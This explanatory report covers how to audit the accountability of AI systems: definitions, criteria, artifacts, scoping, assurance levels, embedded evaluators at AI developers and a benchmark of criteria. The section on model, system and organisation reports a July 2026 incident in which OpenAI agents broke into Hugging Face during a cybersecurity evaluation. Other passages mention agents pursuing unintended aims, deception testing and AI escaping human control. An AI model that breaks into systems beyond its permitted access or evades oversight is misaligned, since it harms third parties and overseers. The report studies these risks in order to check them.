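# Auditing the accountability of AI systems: criteria, documentation and technical evidence

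## What an audit of AI accountability is

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, score fraud risks, answer customers and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks alone. When one of these systems does harm, people usually want to know who decided what, on what grounds, and who will put the harm right. An audit of AI accountability is an independent examination of whether the people behind the system can answer those questions, with evidence, for someone entitled to ask.

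Auditing AI accountability borrows from political science, which has studied how officials answer for their conduct, and from accountancy, which has studied how an outsider can check a claim. The two share a history. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, Bovens traces the word "accountability" to Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to report a count of what they owned. Now it is mostly the authorities who owe an account to citizens.

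### Accountability as a relation

Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official, a company or an agency, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The forum may be a regulator, a court, a board or sometimes a journalist. The actor must have a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum must be able to question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences as a result. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable" as praise, close to "honest" or "well run", which an auditor cannot test.

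Account-giving usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. A company that publishes a safety report nobody can question has completed only the first stage.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, because an actor who cannot face consequences is merely volunteering information. Consequences only have to be possible, and the forum need not have the power to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but leave it to parliament to press the minister. So an auditor who finds that a company's ethics board reviews every product launch still has to ask who could act on a bad review, because the board is only an adviser if nobody could.

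Two difficulties that Bovens describes in public bodies also arise with AI. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. With an AI product, the contributors also include data suppliers, the developer of the underlying model, the firm that adapts it and the customer who configures it. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. The second is "many eyes", where one actor may answer to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. Satisfying a data protection authority, for example, may do little to help a company satisfy an employment tribunal.

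Accountability is separate from accuracy. Suppose two employers use software to screen job applications. The first employer's tool wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 qualified applicants, but nobody recorded who chose the cut-off score, the vendor refuses to discuss it, and rejected applicants have nowhere to complain. The second employer's tool wrongly rejects 15 in every 100, but the head of recruitment approved the cut-off, wrote down the reasons, kept the records, and must answer to a regulator that can order the employer to reconsider every rejection. The second system is accountable, although it is currently much less accurate than the first.

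Bovens had public institutions in mind. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a literature review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines what the relation involves for AI systems. The review searched five databases, found 880 articles and kept 67 for close reading, then sorted their contents into six themes with 13 dimensions. The right-hand column applies each theme to the hiring tool.

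| Theme | Dimensions | Question about a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Errors and biases; consequences of use; violations of law or contract | What event starts the demand for an account? |
| Entity | Individuals; organisations; algorithmic actors | Who has to answer: the vendor, the employer, a named manager? |
| Situation | The AI lifecycle, from conception to use | At which stage did the conduct in question take place? |
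| Forum | Individuals; organisations | Who may ask: the rejected applicant, a regulator, a court? |
| Criteria | Laws; standards | By what yardstick does the forum judge? |
| Sanctions | Punitive measures; redress | What can follow: a fine, a dismissal, a second look at the application? |

"Algorithmic actors" is an unusual entry. Some scholars have proposed that an AI system might itself be accountable, but as Nguyen and colleagues note, the law does not recognise an algorithm as a person, so the people and organisations that made or influenced it must answer for it. An auditor may treat an AI agent's fluent explanation of its own actions as evidence, but a person or organisation must still account for those actions.

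The literature also covers the six themes unevenly. Of the 425 passages that the reviewers coded under them, 182 concern the entity that is responsible, 55 the forum it answers to, and 38 the sanctions it may face. Anyone who compiles audit criteria from this literature should expect to find plenty on the entity but little on the forum and sanctions, which are the parts that make the relation one of accountability in Bovens's sense.

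### How an audit differs from its neighbours

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. "Independent" here means that the assessors are operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, so a company's own staff can qualify. Researchers use the terms "internal" and "external" inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract with the target "internal". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would call the same hired firm "external" if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. A reader who sees either term in an audit report should therefore check whether the target paid the auditor.

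A model evaluation measures how a system behaves, for example how often it answers correctly or how its errors fall across groups. It can supply evidence to an audit, but on its own it may not concern a particular deployment, and nobody may be required to respond to the result. Birhane and colleagues excluded abstract studies of that kind from their survey of audits. A model evaluation also leaves most of the organisation unexamined. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can cause harm even if its developer only uses it in-house. They therefore want auditors of the leading developers to examine internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as the models. The argument is even stronger for an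 accountability audit, because testing a model cannot show who approved its release.

An impact assessment examines what a system might do to people. Its output is open-ended, typically a ranked list of risks with reasons. Lam and colleagues distinguish this from an audit, which has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. The two are compatible, since an auditor can check whether the company carried out an impact assessment before launch and whether anybody acted on it.

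People most often confuse accountability with transparency. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability but not sufficient for it, because published information need not come before any particular forum. Nguyen and colleagues draw on earlier work to distinguish the two: transparency lets outsiders see for themselves how a system works, while accountability obliges someone to tell them how it works and why. Transparency also has a practical limit, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read these confidential details and report a conclusion.

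### Target, criteria, evidence, finding

Every audit has the same basic parts, whatever the industry. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria.

The target is what the auditor examines. For the hiring tool, it might be one employer's use of the software during 2026, including the contract with the vendor and the desk that handles complaints. A criterion is a requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence, such as "Before first use, a named manager approved the cut-off score and recorded the reasons." Lam and colleagues add that a criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. Evidence is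 verifiable information that bears on the criterion, which here could be the signed approval and the software's configuration history. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criterion. If the history shows the cut-off in use on 3 March but the approval is dated 20 March, the employer did not meet the criterion, however sensible the cut-off was. The auditor then weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion.

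The auditor may test the system or check evidence from tests run by the organisation under audit (the auditee). Either way, the evidence will rarely settle things beyond doubt. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". The standard governs engagements in which an accountant vouches for something other than past financial statements. These engagements involve at least three parties: one responsible for the subject matter, a practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the report. They correspond roughly to the actor, the auditor and the forum in an accountability audit.

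### Five marks of a suitable criterion

Much of the difficulty in an AI audit lies in the criteria, and ISAE 3000 is the most useful guide to them that accountancy offers. The IAASB lists five characteristics that criteria must have before a practitioner may accept the work, and Lam and colleagues cite the same five for audits of algorithms. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) includes no project to revise the standard, so the list is not about to change. The examples below show how these characteristics separate suitable criteria from unsuitable ones for the hiring tool, with a regulator as the intended user.

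| Mark | Meaning | Good criterion | Bad criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users decide | A named manager can suspend the tool and has written authority to do so | The vendor employs at least ten data scientists |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing likely to change the users' decisions | The employer reports error rates for each legally protected group, and how many applicants it left out of the calculation | The employer reports one overall error rate |
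| Reliability | Different auditors in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results | The employer answered every request for an explanation within 30 days, by the timestamps in its case system | The employer answers requests promptly |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Every rejection in a random sample from the full year has a recorded reason | Every rejection in a sample chosen by the employer has a recorded reason |
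| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | Each rejection notice names the main reasons and the office that hears complaints | Attribution fidelity exceeds 0.8 for adverse outputs |

The IAASB also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, which excludes much corporate AI policy. For example, "The company takes responsibility for its models" gives an auditor no standard against which to measure the company's conduct.

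The marks can conflict. A 30-day deadline for explanations is reliable, because any two auditors would agree on whether it was met, but an employer could meet it with useless replies. Also requiring each explanation to be "meaningful" makes the criteria more complete but less reliable, because two auditors will disagree about some of the explanations. The IAASB leaves the relative weight of each mark to professional judgement, which seems right, though two competent auditors could then defend different lists of criteria.

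Unless there are signs to the contrary, the IAASB lets practitioners presume that criteria are suitable if they are set in law, or if they come from recognised expert bodies with a transparent process and meet the users' needs. Criteria written for one engagement are not presumed suitable, and they are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if those users helped choose the criteria, so there is reason for some suspicion when an AI company picks its own. If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the auditor can examine that part alone, but may then need to make clear in the report that it does not cover the whole.

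### Auditability, and two kinds of artifact

Even a well-written criterion is useless without evidence. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artifacts to answer concrete questions about an AI system. An artifact is any document, record, file or system component that can serve as evidence. Under this definition, auditability depends on the question. For example, a hiring tool may be fully auditable on which version of the model scored an applicant, but not at all on why the employer preferred the vendor.

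Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat auditability as a property of the system and the processes around it, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They distinguish it from explainability, since a model that nobody can interpret may still be auditable if its operator kept good records of how it was built, tested and used. They find a legal basis for such records in the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation and logs. Nguyen and colleagues class auditability, like transparency, as something that facilitates accountability, and caution that a single property of a system is rarely sufficient. Even complete logs, for example, do not create a forum to which the operator must answer.

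Waltersdorfer and colleagues divide artifacts into static and dynamic. Static artifacts are documents that people update infrequently, such as a record of design decisions or a map of stakeholders. Dynamic artifacts are traces that a system generates in training or operation, such as status logs and output logs. In one of their two industrial cases, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key details from environmental permits. The people who ran the system wanted to know how its average confidence for each type of detail changed over time, and legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had succeeded. Answering both questions required dynamic artifacts: version numbers, timestamps, completion states, confidence values and users' corrections. In the other case, which concerned health data, an auditor could ask whether the platform had actually checked patients' consent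 while it collected their data, which a written consent policy could not show.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues note that collecting everything is seldom feasible, can endanger privacy, and can produce so many traces that the system becomes opaque. Auditors therefore have to settle their questions first. Answering questions about accountability usually requires both static and dynamic artifacts. Static artifacts record what people decided and the reasons they gave, and can be written after the event. Dynamic artifacts record what the system did and when, but generally not why. In the hiring example, auditors needed both an approval (static) and a configuration history (dynamic) to show that the manager had signed off the cut-off score seventeen days late.

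## Deciding who and what is audited, and how deeply

The approval and the configuration history were useful because the audit covered the employer's use of one tool over one year. An audit of the vendor might have found neither. Auditors choose whom and what to audit, and over what period, before they write any criteria, and a bad choice is hard to repair later. Strong evidence does not help a rejected applicant if it concerns the wrong company or a version of the tool that nobody uses any more.

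### The party that has to answer

An AI system usually involves three kinds of organisation. A developer builds it, a deployer uses it, and suppliers provide parts of it, such as training data or an underlying model. For the hiring tool, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

A practical way to choose between auditing the employer, the vendor and a supplier is to ask who could have acted differently in the conduct under dispute. The employer set the cut-off score and should answer for it. If the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, the vendor is probably the better auditee, because it chose the training data and can retrain the model. One audit of a vendor can also serve hundreds of customers, though it cannot show how any of them used the tool. An audit of the employer covers the decision as the applicant experienced it, but the employer may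 have no right to inspect the software. Auditing a supplier makes sense if the problem traces back to its component, and usually requires a contract or a law that gives the auditor access.

An auditor who cannot reach the vendor can still check whether the employer did what was in its own power, such as requesting error rates before buying the software and securing a contractual right to the logs. An employer that did neither is accountable for those omissions, whatever the software contains.

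A developer that uses its own AI has to answer both for how it built the system and for how it uses it. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed the risk that AI agents built and used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would pursue aims their developers did not intend.

### Model, system or organisation

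The next choice is the unit of audit, which can be a model, a system or an organisation. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with the software, settings and people around it. An organisation includes all its systems and the procedures and powers it uses to run them.

Of models, systems and organisations, models are the easiest to test, and another auditor can repeat the test. Systems are closer to the people affected, since a job applicant's outcome depends on the cut-off and the recruiter as well as the model's score. Auditing the organisation is slow and intrusive, but it is the only way to find out who had authority to approve or stop an action, so most accountability audits need at least part of it.

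Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole from a partial or simplified unit. Suppose the vendor's model scores men and women equally well, but the employer's recruiters routinely overrule good scores for applicants returning from parental leave. An auditor who tested only the model and concluded that the hiring process was fair would be making this error. Judging a part from the whole is also unsafe, because a company with an excellent approval procedure may have skipped it for this tool.

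At AI developers, the error is often to test only the final version of a model, just before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues against relying on such tests. Like Brundage and colleagues, it is concerned about internal use and the controls around a model. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

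Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit can still concentrate on one domain, provided that audits across the industry cover the rest. The auditor's conclusion must apply only to the unit audited.

### Period and version

AI systems change so often that an audit finding means little without a date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically if one of them fails. They propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically and in depth, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

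METR's multi-company report covers a fixed window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up AI research, assesses the models of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The date matters because a threshold is useful only if the company notices in time that a model has crossed it.

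Documents have versions too. When METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, it published one review of the text it originally received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. If only the corrected text were reviewed, a company could correct its report during the audit and leave no record of what it first claimed.

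Accountability audits usually need to cover a longer period than performance tests. An audit of the hiring tool's use in 2026 has to include the purchase and the approval of the cut-off score, which may date from 2025, and extend far enough into 2027 for complaints made in December to be answered.

### The forum that will use the result

A regulator needs findings tied to legal duties, a court needs evidence about one decision, and a board needs to know what to change. The public needs a conclusion it can understand without seeing trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest using one audit for several forums, with the full report going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version going to everyone else.

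The client may have other readers in mind. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm. They reported growing demand and said their clients mainly wanted assurance to help manage stakeholders and reputation. This motive is legitimate, but it gives a client reason to prefer topics on which it expects to do well. Naming the forum at the start helps the auditor resist this preference. If a labour regulator will use the report, for example, the auditor has grounds to insist on covering how complaints are handled, even if the client finds the subject awkward.

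### Testing the system or checking the auditee's tests

In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system, while in indirect verification the auditee tests it and the auditor checks the evidence. OpenAI describes direct assessments in which outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. For GPT-5, these teams tested areas including deception, offensive cybersecurity and the planning of laboratory work.

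METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows how much indirect verification can achieve. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing doubtful, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

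METR nevertheless agreed with the claim. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own evaluations. Direct assessment therefore supplied part of what Anthropic's evidence lacked. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic had not shown what it claimed.

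Indirect verification can draw on more than a finished report. In the updated version of this review, METR also used non-public material from an earlier review: a copy of the report then under review that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Direct assessment lets the auditor look for problems the auditee never considered or would rather not find. However, it costs more and cannot show why past decisions were made, such as why a manager chose a particular cut-off score. The auditor needs records for that, and can depend less on the auditee by taking them from the source, for example by exporting the configuration history personally instead of accepting a screenshot. Sewandono found a similar limit in dashboards that monitor an AI system's performance, which could cover technical parts of an audit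 but did not adequately cover matters such as human oversight.

Either method requires access, and different kinds of access answer different questions.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | A question it can answer about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Do identical applications with different names receive different scores? |
| White-box | The model's internal workings | Does the score rely on something that stands in for age? |
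| Records | Code, data, test results, logs, approvals | Who approved the cut-off score, and when? |
| People | Interviews with staff | Did the manager named as responsible know about the role? |

Giving auditors more access takes time and exposes secrets, so it is not always better. Brundage and colleagues propose that access should be proportional to the audit's scope and the confidence it aims for. Particularly sensitive material might go only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive to share, they suggest AI-generated summaries, although the auditors would need some reason to trust them.

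### Choosing topics by materiality

Even after the party, unit and period are settled, an auditor usually has more possible questions than they can pursue. The auditors Sewandono interviewed drew questions from many published frameworks, and had trouble combining them and deciding which were relevant. Sewandono identified fourteen such frameworks and merged them into one, with questions under seven headings, including human oversight, robustness and accountability.

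To choose among the questions, Sewandono adapted the materiality assessment used in corporate sustainability reporting. A company cannot report on every environmental, social and governance matter, so it asks which topics matter most to its stakeholders and to the business, and reports on those. In Sewandono's version, the auditor first learns how the AI system works and decides from whose perspective to audit it. Stakeholders then rank the topics, and the auditor turns the highest-ranked ones into audit questions.

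Sewandono ran a mock audit of Public Eye, the City of Amsterdam's AI system for monitoring crowds, from the perspective of the people whose data it processes. The stakeholders consulted included frequent and occasional visitors. The audit produced a list of questions about privacy, transparency and fairness.

The trial showed that an auditor can carry out the procedure, but no real audit followed, so it could not show whether the resulting audit would find more problems. Sewandono recommends developing the method further with auditors from several firms. The method also presents a difficulty for accountability audits, because accountability was one of the seven headings but is not among the three topics on the final list. People walking through a monitored square may reasonably care more about their privacy than about who signed the approval, but without the approval nobody can establish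 who should answer for a breach of privacy. Stakeholder rankings therefore seem useful for deciding which harms and decisions to examine, but poorly suited to deciding whether to ask who was responsible for them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different grounds for confidence in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference in audits of "frontier" developers, those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art.

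| Level | Basis for the conclusion | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The peak of existing practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a fuller view of risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
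| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word, so a high level doesn't mean that the company's practices are good. An AAL-1 audit may find much better practices than an AAL-4 audit.

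Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally possible. The difficulty is clearest at the top level, where auditors would have to rule out models or records that the company has not disclosed. Checking every record the company hands over cannot do this. Auditors would need a trustworthy way to account for everything the company's computers do, and the authority and staff to use it.

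Two of the paper's eight recommendations address this gap: funders should support research into making AI systems easier to audit, and the most advanced companies should take part in early trials of AAL-3 methods and, later, AAL-4 methods. Two more aim to improve audit quality through independent checks on audits and a body to oversee auditors. To increase the supply of auditors, the paper recommends accreditation and legal protection for good-faith auditing. To increase demand for audits, it recommends that governments settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks and make audits part of public procurement.

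The scale can also be useful outside frontier AI. An auditor of the hiring tool who saw only documents selected by the employer should say so beside the conclusion, with or without a numbered level.

### Embedded assessors in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began to let outside assessors work inside their offices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and presented this as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing confidential information. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people receive company hardware and workspace, can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and can publish without a company veto.

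These terms were a clear change from earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an older agreement and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and the review's conclusions did not change.

The first assessment under the new access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important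 evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's access at Anthropic looks like AAL-2. The assessors see a great deal of non-public information and can check the company's statements against internal systems. But the October assessment covered only one subject, while AAL-2 calls for a view across the company, and the arrangement would not let METR rule out deliberate concealment. Outside readers must also take METR's word for much of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, regards that as a serious problem while there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Letting more experts see the evidence helps if they can interpret it in different ways.

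OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms of their assessments differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Most of the remaining detail comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

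| Assessor at OpenAI | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings on that run, subject to OpenAI's publication protocol |
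| Transluce | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documentation | A report on released models only, after possible redactions |
| Goodfire | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the smaller conditions strongly affect accountability. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. This protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but also gives it some control over the testimony that best explains why people made a decision. Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access as it works, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's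 board will receive the unredacted findings, including those about unreleased models, so at least one forum with some power over the company will see the whole result.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

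On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the projects of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at OpenAI seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors see material that outside testers rarely saw before, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. But each assessor agreed with OpenAI in advance which part of the company it would examine, and a sound result about one training run or one set of tests would not justify a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole. Goodfire's work is harder to place because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so it is closer to technical consulting than to an audit.

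## Listing what can be checked

After settling the scope, an auditor needs a list of things to check. Starting from one of the many published lists makes the auditor less likely to overlook something obvious. But these lists tend to mix checks on accountability with checks on software quality, and some entries have no agreed method of checking, so the auditor has to sort a published list before using it.

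### A benchmark of 56 criteria

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes one of the most detailed lists, the system accountability benchmark. Gursoy and Kakadiaris compiled it from the literature and revised it after consulting experts. It covers software that makes or informs decisions about people, for example by estimating credit risk or the chance that a defendant will reoffend.

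Decision systems of this kind are older than machine learning. In 1978 the district attorney's office in Harris County, Texas, developed a scale of seven questions, including ones about previous offences and family in the area, to help decide who should await trial in jail. The scale fit on one page, so a lawyer could read all of it and dispute an answer. Newer systems may use hundreds of inputs, so an auditor has to reconstruct from records which inputs a system used and how.

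The benchmark is a matrix. Its rows are the data the model learns from or works with, the model itself, the source code, and the whole system in its social setting. Its columns are development (records of how people built and used the software), assessment (estimates of the software's qualities), mitigation (ways to prevent or reduce its shortcomings), and assurance (guarantees about the software and its use). Each column has 14 criteria.

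| | Development | Assessment | Mitigation | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (14) | Data dictionary; datasheet on collection, composition, motivation and preprocessing | Privacy; fairness; label quality; inspectability | Anonymisation; security | Data protection; datasheet on maintenance and uses |
| Model (15) | Reproducibility; design transparency; documentation; model selection | Interpretability; fairness; adversarial testing | Adversarial training; added explanations; fairness correction; private training | Privacy; actual use; documented capabilities; explainability |
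| Code (10) | Reproducibility; design transparency; documentation | Privacy; security; testing cards | Code review; team diversity | Developer certification; due diligence on ownership |
| System (17) | Development documentation; maintenance plans | Public awareness; risk to humans; operator training; accuracy | Fairness monitoring; performance monitoring; human oversight; remedies for harm; feedback mechanism; security | Operational record keeping; actual use; acceptance criteria; insurance; risk rating |

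Gursoy and Kakadiaris split the datasheet, a structured description of a dataset, into six criteria. A model is interpretable if technical experts can work out how it reached a decision, and explainable if ordinary people can. Adversarial testing means giving the model inputs designed to make it fail, and adversarial training uses such inputs to make it more resistant.

The matrix shows gaps better than it separates subjects. Fairness, for example, appears four times: in the training data, in the model's outputs, as a correction technique and as something to monitor in use. An employer that tested its hiring tool for bias only before launch would do well on some of these and fail on monitoring. Some placements are also odd. Operational record keeping is under assurance, even though Gursoy and Kakadiaris define the development column as the one for record keeping.

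Five of the mitigation criteria are conditional, so the auditor has to consider whether the system needs the technique as well as whether it has it. For example, a tool that holds no personal data does not fail for lacking anonymisation, and an auditor who only counted missing items would underrate it.

### Five criteria in detail

Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe most criteria in a few sentences and leave detailed guidelines to later work. The artifacts and failures below show how an auditor might apply five of the criteria to the hiring tool.

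Design transparency, in the development column, requires the developer to document design decisions so that someone can trace a later problem to a particular decision and the people responsible. The relevant artifacts are design minutes, change requests and the code history. Suppose the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history. If the records are good, the auditor can trace this to an input called "months since last job", the engineer who proposed it, the manager who approved it and the alternatives they rejected. Even a polished description of the finished model would fail this criterion if it omitted names and reasons. The matching criterion for code covers smaller choices that can matter just as much, such as a programmer's decision to treat a missing employment date as a ten-year gap.

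The system accuracy criterion, in the assessment column, requires an appropriate measure, a suitable test set and an acceptable result. If an employer rejects 95% of applicants, a tool that rejected everyone would agree with the employer 95% of the time, so overall accuracy would be a poor measure. The auditor needs the test report, a description of the applicants in the test set, and the record of who accepted the result. An excellent score on warehouse applicants would not meet the criterion if the employer used the tool to hire nurses. Gursoy and Kakadiaris do not set a minimum score. A separate criterion covers acceptance documents, which key stakeholders should help to develop.

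Human oversight belongs to the mitigation column. Gursoy and Kakadiaris distinguish systems in which a person must consent to each decision, systems in which a person can overturn a decision, and systems with no human oversight. A system with no oversight cannot satisfy the criterion, even if its use is trivial, and riskier uses need more human involvement. The artifacts are the oversight policy, the software permissions and the record of overrides. An employer would fail if its policy let recruiters overrule a score but the software gave them no way to do so. The criterion covers only whether oversight exists and is designed appropriately, so an auditor should also check that people use it. For example, if a recruiter accepted all 4,000 recommendations in a year, the time spent on each review would help the auditor judge whether the recruiter agreed with them or approved them without consideration.

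Remedies for harm, which also fall under mitigation, apply even if nobody was negligent or acted in bad faith. The organisation needs a procedure for matching the remedy to the seriousness of the harm, and the auditor judges whether remedies are available, sufficient and effective. A written policy can show only that remedies are available. To judge whether they are sufficient and effective, the auditor has to follow individual complaints to the end, checking, for example, whether a wrongly rejected applicant got a fresh review while the job was still open. An apology six months after the employer filled the post would probably not be enough.

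Operational record keeping, in the assurance column, requires infrastructure that can log the system throughout its development and use. The records must include inputs, outputs, model files and details of use, such as times and operators. For the hiring tool, the auditor would ask for the log entry for one rejection and the stored version of the model that produced the score. The employer would fail if each update overwrote the old model, because nobody could reproduce the logged score.

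### Four ways to check a criterion

These five criteria need different kinds of checks. Gursoy and Kakadiaris do not group the whole benchmark by method of checking, but their definitions mostly make clear where each criterion belongs. Another auditor might classify a few of the entries below differently.

| What the auditor does | Number | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that a document, record or mechanism exists | 22 | Data dictionary; six datasheet criteria; inspectability; anonymisation; reproducibility (model, code); adversarial training; added explanations; fairness correction; private training; testing cards; monitoring (fairness, performance); operational record keeping; developer certification; due diligence; development documentation |
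| Judges whether a document or procedure is good enough | 15 | Design transparency (model, code); documentation (model, code); model selection; maintenance plans; data protection; documented capabilities; acceptance criteria; code review; human oversight; remedies for harm; feedback mechanism; operator training; risk to humans |
| Measures or tests a property | 16 | Privacy (data, model, code); fairness (data, model); label quality; security (data, code, system); interpretability; explainability; adversarial testing; accuracy; public awareness; actual use (model, system) |
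| Has no settled method | 3 | Insurance; team diversity; risk rating |

Checking that something exists takes little effort, and two auditors will usually agree on the result. It is also the easiest check for an auditee to satisfy with an empty form. An auditor can sometimes replace it with a more demanding check. The reproducibility criterion, for example, requires only that a mechanism for it exists, but the auditor could rerun the model on stored inputs and compare the scores.

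Judging quality depends heavily on the auditor. Gursoy and Kakadiaris accept this for most documentation criteria, because nobody can reasonably reduce a design record to a number.

Someone still has to choose the measure, even though measurement looks more objective. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 30 of 100 from another. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors in either group, yet it selects 50% of one and 30% of the other. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to reject qualified people from the first group or select unqualified people from the second. As Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out, the choice between such notions of fairness depends on values. The auditor should therefore recalculate the result and also find out who chose the measure and why.

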